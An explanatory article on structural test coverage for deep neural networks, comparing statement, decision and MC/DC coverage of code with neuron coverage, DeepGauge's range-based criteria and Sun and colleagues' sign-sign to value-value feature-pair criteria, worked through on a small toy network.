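# Structural coverage criteria for deep neural networks and how they differ from code coverage such as MC/DC

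## Code coverage, MC/DC and why they say little about a neural network

Structural coverage measures how much of a system's internal structure a set of tests has exercised. Programmers have long used it on ordinary code, where the structure consists of statements, branches and logical expressions. The strictest form in wide use is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which aviation rules require for the most critical airborne software. Since 2017 researchers have proposed counterparts for neural networks, whose structure consists of layers of simple computing units called neurons. The first counted the neurons that the tests activate. A later family, modelled on MC/DC, requires tests in which a simpler feature of the network affects a more complex one. People disagree about whether either kind of measure is useful.

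A test suite is the set of inputs on which developers test a system, along with the expected outputs where these are known. A coverage criterion lists the items a test suite must exercise, and coverage is the fraction of those items it does exercise. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) writes coverage as a function that takes a network, a set of test objectives and a test suite and returns a number between 0 and 1. Code coverage follows the same idea, with a program in place of the network.

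Engineers use the coverage figure mainly to decide when they have tested enough, because nobody can try every input to a real program. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written for NASA, calls coverage "a measure, not a method or a test". In the setting it describes, engineers write the tests from the requirements and only afterwards check which code those tests ran. If no test reached a piece of code, they ask whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. An engineer who instead reads the code and writes a test to reach the untested part will raise the figure without answering that question, and will be tempted to accept whatever the code outputs as correct.

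### From statements to conditions

Statement coverage only requires the tests to run every statement at least once, so it can miss simple errors. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a two-line program: if x > 1 and y = 0, divide z by x; then, if z = 2 or y > 1, add 1 to z. The single input x = 2, y = 0, z = 4 runs both assignments, so one test gives full statement coverage. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line, the same test would have run the same statements and produced the same result.

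Branch coverage requires the tests to take every branch at each decision point in the program. The two-line program therefore needs at least one more test, in which the conditions of its if-statements are false.

The next, stricter criteria concern the logic inside the choice. A condition is a single true-or-false test, such as x > 1. A decision is a Boolean expression built from conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Decision coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false during testing. For a plain if-statement, this is the same as branch coverage, but a decision can also occur where the program doesn't branch. For example, an assignment that stores "A and D" in a variable contains a decision, although the same line runs next whether the result is true or false.

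A test of the decision "A or B" can be written as TF if A is true and B is false. The tests TF and FF give full decision coverage, but B is never true, so a program that omitted B would also pass. Condition coverage instead requires each condition to take both values. TF and FT achieve this, but the decision is true in both tests. TT and FF provide both kinds of coverage, but they give the same results whether the decision is "A or B", "A and B", A alone or B alone.

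### Modified condition/decision coverage

MC/DC closes this gap by also requiring the tests to show that each condition independently affects its decision. Testers usually show this with an independence pair, which is two tests that differ only in that condition and produce different outcomes. For "A or B", the tests TF, FT and FF are enough.

Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), work through a slightly larger decision, ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4), with four tests:

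| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | T | F | F |
| 2 | T | F | T | T |
| 3 | F | F | T | F |
| 4 | F | T | T | T |

Tests 1 and 2 take each condition, and the decision, through both values, so they alone give full condition coverage and full decision coverage. They are still poor tests, because both would pass if the programmer had written only a > 3, or only c ≠ 4, instead of the whole decision. Test 4 exposes the first mistake and test 3 exposes the second.

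Tests 2 and 3 are an independence pair for a > 3, because only that condition changes between them and the decision goes from true to false. In the same way, tests 3 and 4 are a pair for b = 0, and tests 1 and 4 are a pair for c ≠ 4.

In general n conditions need at least n + 1 tests, provided that each condition occurs once. Chilenski (2001), in *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, builds the smallest possible suite one condition at a time. The first condition needs two tests, one for each of its values. Every further condition can borrow one test from those in hand, but the partner has to be new, because the tests in hand differ from one another only in the earlier conditions and all hold the new one at the same value. Exhaustive testing of the same decision takes 2ⁿ tests. With 36 conditions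 the comparison is 37 tests against about 69 billion, and at a hundred tests a second the 69 billion would take nearly 22 years. (Decisions that long are rare. Among some 20,000 Boolean expressions from five airborne systems that Hayhurst and colleagues tabulate, two had 36 conditions or more and about four in five had just one. For a decision with one condition, MC/DC asks for nothing beyond decision coverage.)

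Unique-cause MC/DC holds every other condition fixed while one changes. If the outcome also changes, that condition must have caused it, so nobody has to analyse the logic. This form fails when a condition occurs twice, as in "(A and B) or (A and C)", because a tester cannot change the first A without changing the second. Masking MC/DC lets other conditions change too, as long as the logic of the expression guarantees that they could not have influenced the outcome. A false input to an "and" masks the other input, and so does a true input to an "or".

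In the worked decision, all three conditions change between tests 1 and 2, so the pair doesn't count under unique-cause MC/DC. Under masking MC/DC it is a valid pair for c ≠ 4, because "(a > 3) or (b = 0)" is true in both tests and only c can have changed the outcome. If (T, T, F) replaces test 1, the suite still satisfies masking MC/DC but no longer satisfies the unique-cause form. Masking can in theory need fewer tests, roughly twice the square root of n for n conditions, which for 76 conditions means 18 tests where unique cause needs 77. It saves no tests for up to three conditions, and Hayhurst and colleagues expect the two forms to need the same number in general. Chilenski recommended masking as the standard form, largely because it gives engineers more pairs to choose from.

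Chilenski uses a simple model to estimate how likely tests are to catch a mistake, defined as implementing the wrong Boolean function. Three conditions have eight combinations of values and therefore 256 possible functions. Four tests determine four of the eight outcomes, which leaves 16 functions that fit, 15 of them wrong; two tests leave 64. This gives a 94 per cent chance of catching a wrong function with the four tests and 75 per cent with two. The model is crude because it treats every wrong function as equally likely, which programmers' slips surely are not, and considers only the number of tests, so any four different ones would score 94 per cent. Chilenski does not base the case for MC/DC on this model, and holds that the main use of coverage is to check and improve the process that produced the tests.

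Coverage also depends on how the programmer writes the expression. Suppose one statement computes "(a > 3) or (b = 0)" and stores the result, and a second statement combines that result with c ≠ 4. The program computes the same function, but tests 1, 2 and 3 now give full MC/DC for each statement, so test 4 is unnecessary. Hayhurst and colleagues give an example of this form. This dependence on how the code is written is a nuisance in ordinary programs, but it is the main problem when measuring coverage of neural networks.

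### What the code of a network leaves out

A feedforward neural network is a function that passes its input through a series of layers. The first layer holds the input itself, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image. The last has one number for each possible answer, and the network's answer, its label, is whichever has the largest number. The layers in between are the hidden layers. Each neuron there takes the values v₁, v₂ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the products to a constant, the bias:

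u = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ

The neuron then applies an activation function to u. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs u if u is positive and zero otherwise. A training procedure, rather than a person, adjusts the weights and biases until the network's answers fit a large set of examples.

The sign of a neuron is +1 if the ReLU passes its value unchanged and −1 if the ReLU sets it to zero. The signs of all neurons for one input make up that input's activation pattern. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work on MC/DC for networks, has a toy network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and biases of zero. The neurons of the first hidden layer have weights (4, 1), (0, −2) and (−1, 1). The input (0, 1) therefore gives sums of 1, −2 and 1, and signs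 of +1, −1 and +1. In the second hidden layer the sums are 3, −2 and 8, so the signs are again +1, −1 and +1. The input (0.1, 0.1) gives first-layer sums of 0.5, −0.2 and 0. These values differ from those for the first input, but the signs are the same, because a sum of zero counts as unchanged. In the second layer the sums are 1, 1.5 and −0.5, so two of the three signs flip even though the first layer's signs did not change.

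The program behind this network is essentially a loop that, for each neuron in each layer, multiplies, adds and compares the result with zero. Both inputs run every line of it. Suppose the comparison is an if-statement inside the loop. The input (0, 1) leaves some neurons on and switches others off, so the decision "u ≥ 0" comes out both true and false in a single run. Because that decision has only one condition, this one input gives full statement, decision and MC/DC coverage. The coverage figure would almost certainly be the same if the trained weights were replaced with random ones, even though the network would then recognise nothing. The difference between a good network and a useless one lies entirely in the weights, which the program reads as data.

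*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compared line coverage with neuron activation in fifteen networks for recognising digits and photographs, steering cars and detecting malware. Ten randomly picked inputs ran 100 per cent of the Python lines for every network, but drove only between 0.3 and 33.1 per cent of the neurons above a threshold of 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1. For most of the networks, a single random input ran all the code. This shows that line coverage, the weakest form of code coverage, is a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested. The comparison is weaker evidence for the neuron count that *DeepXplore* proposes instead, since any quantity that rises slowly would have looked good in it.

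Cheng, Diehl and colleagues argue in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) that satisfying MC/DC on a neural network's code is either trivial or almost intractable, depending on the activation function. With a smooth function such as the arctangent, the code contains no if-then-else, so one test satisfies the criterion. With ReLU, every neuron contains an if-then-else, and the number of possible branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

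The first half of this is right, but the second half seems overstated, because MC/DC doesn't require combinations of outcomes across different decisions. It requires tests that show the effect of each condition within its own decision, and a ReLU has only one condition. If a programmer wrote the network out neuron by neuron, with a separate if-statement for each, MC/DC would require every neuron to be on in one test and off in another. That is two goals per neuron, although finding an input that switches a particular neuron can be hard. It is the number of possible activation patterns that grows exponentially, reaching up to 64 with only six hidden neurons. MC/DC can therefore require a single test or two goals for every neuron, depending on the activation function and on whether the programmer used a loop, neither of which has much to do with what the network has learned.

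A more basic reason why code coverage measures do not transfer is that no one writes an individual neuron for a purpose. In ordinary software, as Chilenski explains, each statement stands for a function the developers thought the system had to provide, each decision for a situation they thought needed separate handling, and each condition for a boundary between cases. A gap in coverage therefore points to something a developer thought mattered. In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) object to all structural criteria because a developer cannot enforce the meaning of an individual neuron and can only study it after the fact. They prefer to count how many combinations of conditions such as weather and landscape a data set contains. Sun and colleagues agree that control flow does not capture what a network learns in training,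 but conclude that a criterion has to be based on the neurons and the connections between them.

### Adversarial examples and the oracle problem

The faults that testers look for in a network also differ from ordinary bugs. The best-known kind is the adversarial example. Huang and colleagues' formal definition starts from an input that the network and a person label the same way. A second input is an adversarial example if it lies within some small distance of the first and the person would still give it the same label, but the network gives it a different one. The distance may be, for instance, the largest change to any one pixel or the Euclidean distance between the two images. An adversarial example need not come from an adversary. In one of the survey's illustrations, changing a single pixel makes the network classify a green traffic light as red.

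Changes in lighting can cause similar errors. Pei and colleagues show a driving network that correctly steers left at a bend but steers right, into the guardrail, when given a slightly darker version of the same picture. A programmer could step through the code for both pictures and find nothing wrong with any line.

However, someone has to know which turn was right to call the second one a mistake. An oracle determines whether a system behaved correctly on a test. For airborne software, the requirements serve as the oracle. Under the guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues quote, code counts as exercised only if someone has also compared its behaviour with the requirement behind it. Neural networks seldom have such requirements. Engineers train a network to find pedestrians largely because they cannot specify what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. According to Cheng and colleagues, much of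 the specification is implicit in the data.

The obvious test oracle is a person who labels each input, but labelling takes a lot of work. Pei and colleagues note that even a security professional will have trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it. They instead give the same input to several networks trained for the same task. If one steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong, and no one has had to label the input. This method misses mistakes that all the networks share, because their outputs agree.

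The other common substitute is to assume that any input within a chosen distance of a labelled input has the same correct label. If the network's answer differs from that label, the test has failed. All the testing methods that Huang and colleagues review relate to this kind of local robustness. The check takes little effort and can be automated, but distance is only a stand-in for human judgement. If the distance is too large, some of the "errors" will be pictures whose correct label really has changed. If it is small, the oracle applies only to near-copies of labelled inputs. A test from further away that reaches an unfamiliar part of the network will then count towards coverage without anyone knowing whether the network got it right.

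## The case for covering neuron activations

The argument for counting activated neurons comes from code coverage. If a line of code never runs during testing, the results would be the same whatever the line contained, so they provide no evidence about it. Pei and colleagues, who introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore*, apply the same reasoning to neurons. Like a program statement, a neuron transforms the outputs of earlier ones and passes the result on. A neuron that outputs zero has no influence on the neurons after it.

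The toy network from Sun and colleagues shows this. The second neuron of its first hidden layer is off for the inputs (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1). The network therefore multiplies that neuron's weights into the next layer, −7, 6 and 4, by zero, and both tests would give the same results whatever the weights were. A third input, (0, −1), gives the neuron a value of 2 and turns the other two neurons in its layer off, so the sums in the next layer are −14, 12 and 8. A mistake in any of the three weights would change one of these sums.

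Neuron coverage is the fraction of neurons that at least one test activates. If N is the set of neurons, T the test suite, out(n, x) the output of neuron n on input x, and t a threshold that the tester chooses, then

NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

(The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x", but the text makes clear that one input is enough.)

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage. For ReLU neurons and a threshold of zero, the match is exact if the code gives each neuron its own if-statement, which changes the output from a default of zero to the neuron's pre-activation value u when u is positive. Neuron coverage is then the fraction of these assignments that the tests run. Full neuron coverage therefore requires each neuron's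 condition to be true in at least one test, while MC/DC would also require it to be false in at least one.

Pei and colleagues also checked whether different kinds of input activate different neurons in LeNet-5, a 268-neuron network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. An average image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit had 74.2 active neurons in common on average, compared with 45.9 for two images of different digits. A same-digit pair therefore activates about 94 neurons in total and a different-digit pair about 121, so a varied test suite has higher neuron coverage than an equally large suite of near-repeats.

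*NCCR* (2025) reports a similar pattern in three digit-recognition networks, where images of the same digit produced very similar outputs at the same neuron. It concludes that blindly raising coverage is unreasonable, because inputs of different classes should have different coverage. That is a good reason not to try to make a single image activate every neuron, but it matters less for a test suite, which can contain images of every class.

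An example in *DeepXplore* itself shows a harder problem. A network that distinguishes faces from cars has one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. A picture of a clown activates both strongly, and the network misclassifies it as a car. Random testing would probably miss this error, since few faces have red noses. Neuron coverage could miss it too, because an ordinary face and a red car would together activate both neurons, satisfying the criterion without a test on the clown picture.

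### Steering a search with coverage

Pei and colleagues used coverage to guide a search for inputs on which several networks disagree. The search starts from an unlabelled input that all the networks place in the same class c, for instance a photograph they all label as a car. It picks one network j at random, along with a neuron n that no test has activated yet. It then changes the input x step by step to increase

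Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x)

The sum runs over all networks except j. F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence that x belongs to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of neuron n. Increasing the total keeps the other networks' confidence in class c high, lowers network j's confidence in it and pushes the inactive neuron towards activation. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims. The program calculates which small change to each pixel increases the total fastest, makes that change and repeats until the networks assign different classes to the input.

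Extra constraints keep the inputs realistic. In some runs on images, the search could only lighten or darken the whole picture, and in others it could only add small black patches, like dirt on a lens. To keep Android apps working, it could only add entries to the manifest, the file where an app declares its permissions and other properties.

The search was very productive by the standards of 2017. Starting from 2,000 inputs for each of fifteen networks, it found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network. Each took less than a second to find on average, on a laptop. Its tests covered on average 34.4 per cent more neurons than the same number of random test inputs, and 33.2 per cent more than the same number of adversarial examples. Pei and colleagues also added 100 of the new inputs to the training data for digit recognition, labelling them by a majority vote of the networks. This improved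 accuracy by 1 to 3 per cent more than adding random or adversarial images did.

Most of this is evidence for searching for disagreements, whether or not coverage guides the search. One experiment tested the effect of coverage separately by running the search on digits with λ₂ at 0 and then at 1, three times. Including coverage raised the coverage figure by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14 per cent. Pei and colleagues accept that reduction because the inputs became 7 to 30 per cent more diverse and many disagreements may have the same root cause. However, they measured diversity as the average distance between the new images and the starting images. A larger distance shows that the search produced images less like the ones it started from, but it is weaker evidence that the search found more kinds of fault.

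### Measuring each neuron against its training range

Using one threshold for every neuron is crude. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) found that some neurons have large outputs that hardly vary, while others have small outputs that vary a lot. A neuron whose outputs are always small can't be covered if the threshold is even slightly too high. *DeepXplore* also rescales each layer's outputs for each input, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A rescaled value of 0.3 can therefore correspond to different original outputs for two images. At every threshold Ma and colleagues tried, neuron coverage was almost the same for ordinary test images as for adversarial ones.

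They instead run the whole training set through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output. Values between these limits form the neuron's "major function region", and values outside them form its "corner-case region". Three criteria are based on these regions.

k-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

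KMNC(T, k) = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

No code coverage criterion corresponds closely to this. The nearest practice in ordinary testing is to divide an input variable's range into classes and test a value from each.

Neuron boundary coverage sets two goals per neuron, one output above high and one below low:

NBC(T) = (neurons that exceed high + neurons that fall below low) / (2 × |N|)

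This resembles testing a program with values just outside the range it expects. Strong neuron activation coverage uses only the upper goal, so it is the number of neurons that exceed high divided by |N|. Ma and colleagues single out the upper end because some research on interpreting networks suggests that unusually active neurons carry useful patterns.

Suppose a neuron's outputs on the training data ranged from 0 to 10, and k = 5. The sections are then 0–2, 2–4, 4–6, 6–8 and 8–10. The table shows the neuron's coverage after each of five tests, with a threshold of zero for plain neuron coverage:

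| Output on the new test | Neuron coverage | 5-section coverage | Boundary coverage | Strong activation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3.5 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3.9 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 100% | 60% | 50% | 100% |

Plain neuron coverage is complete after the second test. The sections show that no test has produced an output between 4 and 8, which a tester might want to know. The output of 12 doesn't count towards section coverage because it lies outside the training range. If this is a ReLU neuron, boundary coverage can never exceed 50 per cent, because the output is never below zero.

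One criterion subsumes another if full coverage under the first guarantees full coverage under the second. Boundary coverage subsumes strong activation coverage, which for ReLU neurons subsumes neuron coverage at a threshold of zero. Boundary coverage does not subsume k-multisection coverage, because tests could push every neuron beyond both its upper and lower limits without producing any value in between.

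Top-k neuron coverage does not use the training data. It counts the neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. With k = 1, each layer resembles a many-way branch in a program, and the tests must make each neuron the most active one at least once. The neuron in the table might output 12 and still fail this criterion if another neuron in its layer always outputs more. It might also meet the criterion with an output of 3.5 if the others output less. Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, which are the different combinations of most active neurons across all layers. This is similar to path coverage, which requires a test for every route through a program.

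### How quickly coverage fills up

Testers cannot use a measure to decide when to stop if it reaches its maximum too soon. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) report in *TensorFuzz* that Sun and colleagues brought the neuron coverage of a digit classifier close to 100 per cent with 25 random MNIST test images. The standard test set has 10,000 images, so the other 9,975 could add almost nothing to the figure. In the toy network, the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) together activate all six neurons.

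Coverage rises quickly because every test can activate many neurons at once. An average image activates about 31 per cent of the neurons in LeNet-5. If every neuron had a 31 per cent chance of activating on each image, independently of the other images, 25 images would miss fewer than one neuron in a thousand. Real neurons vary much more in how often they activate, and a few may hardly ever do so, but the calculation shows why the number of uncovered neurons falls so fast.

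Raising the threshold slows this down. Usman and colleagues ran the full MNIST test set through LeNet-1, a smaller digit network, and measured 100 per cent coverage at a threshold of 0, 61.9 per cent at 0.2 and 23.8 per cent at 0.75. The same tests on the same network can therefore look complete or poor depending on the threshold, and the network does not determine which threshold is right. Pei and colleagues reported 57.7 per cent for LeNet-1 on the same test set at 0.75. The two teams used separately trained copies of the network, so figures from different studies are not comparable even at the same threshold.

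Finer sections delay saturation for a different reason. *DeepGini* (2019) notes that a single test usually covers one section of each neuron's range. It cannot cover more, because it gives each neuron only one value. With m tests, k-multisection coverage therefore cannot exceed m/k, so 25 images can reach at most 2.5 per cent when k = 1,000. In Usman and colleagues' test of LeNet-1, all 10,000 images reached 95 per cent with 10 sections and 60.2 per cent with 1,000. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs through VGG-19, which has 16,168 neurons, and reached 32.2 per cent with 1,000 sections and 13.5 per cent with 10,000.

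The same limit weakens some of the evidence that Ma and colleagues offer for their criteria. When they added 10,000 adversarial images to the 10,000 MNIST test images, 10,000-section coverage of a network called LeNet-4 rose from 39.7 to 52.3 per cent. They took such increases as a sign that higher coverage could improve the chance of finding defects, though they cautioned that it need not. But they did not compare this result with the effect of adding 10,000 ordinary images, which would probably have raised coverage too. The rise in strong activation coverage, from 13.5 to 27.7 per cent, is more convincing, because ordinary images seldom push a neuron beyond its training range.

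Finer sections still measure each neuron separately. If two neurons have five sections each, five tests can cover all ten sections by putting both neurons in their lowest section, then both in the next, and so on. Those tests try only five of the 25 possible combinations, so they can miss faults like the clown, where each neuron's value is familiar and only the combination is new. With k sections per neuron, k tests could in principle cover a network of any size. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposes a layer-wise measure instead, and also argues that coverage should account for how often a neuron produces each value. Equal sections give a rare range of outputs the same weight as a common one.

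Odena and Goodfellow argue that boundary coverage has the same weakness as neuron coverage, and that a few examples can exercise all of it. They are right that it treats neurons independently, but the measurements in *DeepGauge* suggest that natural inputs don't exercise it easily. The full MNIST test set reached only 9.1 per cent on LeNet-4, and the 5,000 photographs reached 2.8 per cent on VGG-19. Usman and colleagues also measured low coverage, and attribute it to test sets that closely resemble the training data. A tester who wants high boundary coverage will therefore need inputs unlike the training data, some of which may never occur in use.

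Top-k patterns do take combinations into account, but almost every input can produce a different pattern, so counting patterns can be little different from counting inputs. When Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs through ResNet-50, a network with about 94,000 neurons, they counted 4,999 patterns, even with k = 1.

Odena and Goodfellow compare whole combinations of neuron outputs without treating every tiny difference as new. They treat the outputs of a chosen set of neurons as a point in space, and count an input as new coverage only if its point lies more than a fixed distance from every point already recorded. However, Sun and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many such points a network could produce. Without that total, testers can't calculate a coverage percentage, so they have no level at which to call the suite complete.

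Many other proposals have followed. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 studies from a search spanning October 2017 to April 2025. Some of these studies only use existing criteria to generate tests or to decide which inputs are worth labelling. Some newer criteria count interactions between neurons in the same layer, and others group inputs by the similarity of their neuron outputs. "Surprise adequacy" measures how far an input's neuron outputs are from those that the training data produced.

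## The case for covering the effect of one feature on another

Neuron coverage and most of its refinements record what each neuron does on its own. Sun and colleagues argue that this leaves out how a network produces its result, with each layer combining the outputs of the layer before. Neurons in deeper layers tend to respond to more complex properties of the input, which are built from simpler ones. A test suite should therefore make each feature appear and also show the simpler features affecting the more complex ones.

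*Zoom In*, an article about tracing the individual neurons and connections of an image network, gives examples of this build-up. Neurons that respond to curves feed a circle detector, and neurons for wheels and windows feed a car detector. Some groups of connections compute "and", "or" or "exclusive or" over such features, which is very close to what a decision does in code. Neuron coverage counts the wheel and car detectors as covered once each has been activated, possibly by different tests, even if nobody has checked whether wheels make any difference to the car detector.

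A test suite could reach full neuron coverage without including the clown picture from *DeepXplore*. A stricter criterion could require tests to show that the red neuron affects a car neuron in the next layer. A tester would then need two inputs between which both of these neurons switch while the other neurons in the red neuron's layer stay as they are. A face and the same face with a red nose could be such a pair, but so could a grey patch and a red patch. The criterion therefore makes the suite more likely to include the clown picture but doesn't guarantee it.

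### Neurons as conditions and decisions

The decision ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4) combines three conditions into one result, much as the weighted sum u = b + w₁v₁ + … + wₘvₘ combines the outputs of one layer into the value of a neuron in the next. Because of this similarity, Sun and colleagues treat that neuron as a decision and the neurons that feed it as its conditions. A neuron in a middle layer is both a decision for the layer before it and a condition for the layer after it. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still describes MC/DC for networks in this way.

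The definitions apply to features, where a feature is any chosen set of one or more neurons in the same layer. A feature pair consists of a condition feature in one layer and a decision feature in the next. Sun and colleagues consider only adjacent layers because just one simple operation separates such layers. They concede that this choice is empirical and that there are other ways to identify causal changes in a network.

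Sets of neurons are useful in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. The neurons that share a filter form a feature map and detect the same local pattern in different places. Usman and colleagues use whole feature maps as features to make the criteria manageable in large networks. But the definition doesn't require a set of neurons to mean anything, even though the word "feature" suggests it should. A layer of s neurons has 2ˢ − 1 possible features, and Sun and colleagues used arbitrary sets as conditions in tests on a large photograph classifier.

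A Boolean condition can only switch between true and false, but a neuron's output is a number, so Sun and colleagues had to define what counts as a change, and they allow two kinds.

A feature changes sign between two tests if every neuron in it changes sign, and it keeps its sign if none of them does. If only some of its neurons change sign, the feature has neither changed nor kept its sign, so those two tests cannot cover any pair that includes it.

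A feature changes value if a value function g returns "true" for it on the two tests. The tester supplies g, which expresses what the tester considers a significant change. For a single neuron with sums u₁ and u₂ on the two tests, g might require

- an absolute change, |u₁ − u₂| ≥ d
- a relative change, u₁/u₂ > d or u₁/u₂ < 1/d
- a bound on one of the values, such as u₂ > d

For a larger feature, g might measure the distance between the two lists of values. The only restriction is that a computer must be able to evaluate g quickly. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required a decision neuron's sum to grow at least twofold or fivefold, depending on the criterion, and they call these settings empirical.

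### The four criteria

Two kinds of change for the condition and two for the decision give four criteria:

| Criterion | In the condition's layer | In the decision feature |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | The condition feature changes sign and no other neuron does | Changes sign |
| Value-sign (VS) | The condition feature changes value and no neuron changes sign | Changes sign |
| Sign-value (SV) | The condition feature changes sign and no other neuron does | Changes value but keeps its sign |
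| Value-value (VV) | The condition feature changes value and no neuron changes sign | Changes value but keeps its sign |

The toy network has an example of each. Call the three neurons of its first hidden layer c1, c2 and c3, since they act as conditions here, and the three neurons of its second hidden layer d1, d2 and d3. All biases are zero. In matrix form the weights are

W₁ = [4 0 −1; 1 −2 1]

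W₂ = [2 3 −1; −7 6 4; 1 −5 9]

Each row holds the weights on the connections out of one neuron. The top row of W₂, for example, gives the weights from c1 to d1, d2 and d3, which are 2, 3 and −1. For an input (x, y), the sums in the first hidden layer are 4x + y, −2y and y − x. The next table gives the sums before the ReLU for six inputs. As before, a neuron with a sum of zero counts as on.

| Input | c1 | c2 | c3 | d1 | d2 | d3 |
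|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 | 12 | 8 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| (0.1, 0.5) | 0.9 | −1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

**Sign-sign coverage.** When the input changes from (0.1, 0) to (0, −1), c1 switches off, c2 stays on and c3 stays off. In the next layer, d1 switches off, so the two tests SS-cover the pair (c1, d1). Of the four criteria, SS coverage is the closest to MC/DC. The two tests correspond to an independence pair in unique-cause MC/DC, where exactly one condition changes. However, the other condition neurons only have to keep their signs, and their values may change, so people dispute whether a covered pair isolates a cause. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a related paper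 on generating tests, uses only SS coverage out of the four, and only for pairs of single neurons.

**Value-sign coverage.** In a Boolean expression, the decision cannot change unless at least one condition does, but this is not true of a network. Between (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1), c1, c2 and c3 all keep their signs, yet d2 switches on and d3 switches off. SS coverage does not count this case because it requires a condition to change sign, so VS coverage was added for it. Sun and colleagues forbid sign changes in the condition's layer to keep the overall change there small, although values can change a lot without changing sign.

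In their 2018 version, Sun and colleagues called this criterion distance-sign coverage and directly limited how much the whole layer's activations could change. The limit was meant to keep the two inputs similar enough to deserve the same label, because a tester would learn little about the network by flipping a decision neuron with a completely different picture.

**Sign-value coverage.** Between (0, −1) and (0.1, −0.1), c1 again changes sign alone. The sum at d2 falls from 12 to 2.1, a factor of 5.7, but d2 stays on, so these tests do not SS-cover (c1, d2). They do SV-cover it if the tester counts a factor of 5.7 as significant. (They do the same for (c1, d3), where the sum falls from 8 to 0.5. The published table marks d3 as changing sign here, which is a slip.)

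The size of an effect matters because the network chooses the label with the largest output, and one output can overtake another without any hidden neuron switching on or off. Sun and colleagues also hope that searching for large effects between two adjacent layers will lead testers to adversarial examples.

**Value-value (VV) coverage.** Between (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5), no condition neuron changes sign and d3 stays on, so nothing changes in Boolean terms. But d3's sum falls from 8 to 2.7, a factor of 2.96. This change counts if the tester requires a factor of two, but not at the factor of five that Sun and colleagues used in their VV experiments.

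They present this example as covering d3 with any of the three condition neurons. That seems too lenient for c2. Its sum goes from −2 to −1, so its output is zero in both tests and it cannot have contributed to the change in d3. A value function that compared outputs after the ReLU, instead of the sums before it, would exclude c2.

A pair of tests can cover a given feature pair under at most one of the four criteria, because the criteria differ in whether the condition feature and the decision feature each change sign or keep it. For full coverage under all four, a tester therefore needs separate pairs of tests for each criterion.

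### Full neuron coverage with no covered pairs

The coverage figure is the fraction of feature pairs that some two tests in the suite cover. If f is one of the four criteria, O the set of feature pairs and T the test suite, then

M_f(T) = |{α in O : f(α, x₁, x₂) holds for some x₁, x₂ in T}| / |O|

Any two tests in the suite can serve as x₁ and x₂, so m tests give m(m − 1)/2 combinations, or nearly 50 million for the 10,000 MNIST test images. The formula doesn't use the expected outputs, so a pair counts as covered whether the network got both tests right, only one, or neither.

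The difference from neuron coverage shows up in a calculation with the published weights of the toy network. Take each hidden neuron as a feature of its own. There are then nine pairs between the two hidden layers. (Input and output neurons have no ReLU, so strictly the definition gives them no sign, and the calculation leaves them out.)

The suite consists of (0, 1) and (0, −1), which together activate all six hidden neurons and so give 100 per cent neuron coverage at a threshold of zero.

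Between these tests, however, c1, c2 and c3 all change sign. SS and SV coverage require that exactly one of them change sign, while VS and VV coverage require that none do. The suite therefore covers none of the nine pairs under any of the four criteria, whatever value function the tester chooses. In the worked MC/DC example, tests 1 and 2 also changed all three conditions at once.

Because of that gap, the two tests with full neuron coverage could miss a mistake. On (0, 1), c1 and c3 both output 1. Suppose a mistake had swapped their outgoing weights, so that c1 had 1, −5 and 9 and c3 had 2, 3 and −1. The sums at d1, d2 and d3 would still be 3, −2 and 8. On (0, −1) both neurons are off, so the swap makes no difference there either.

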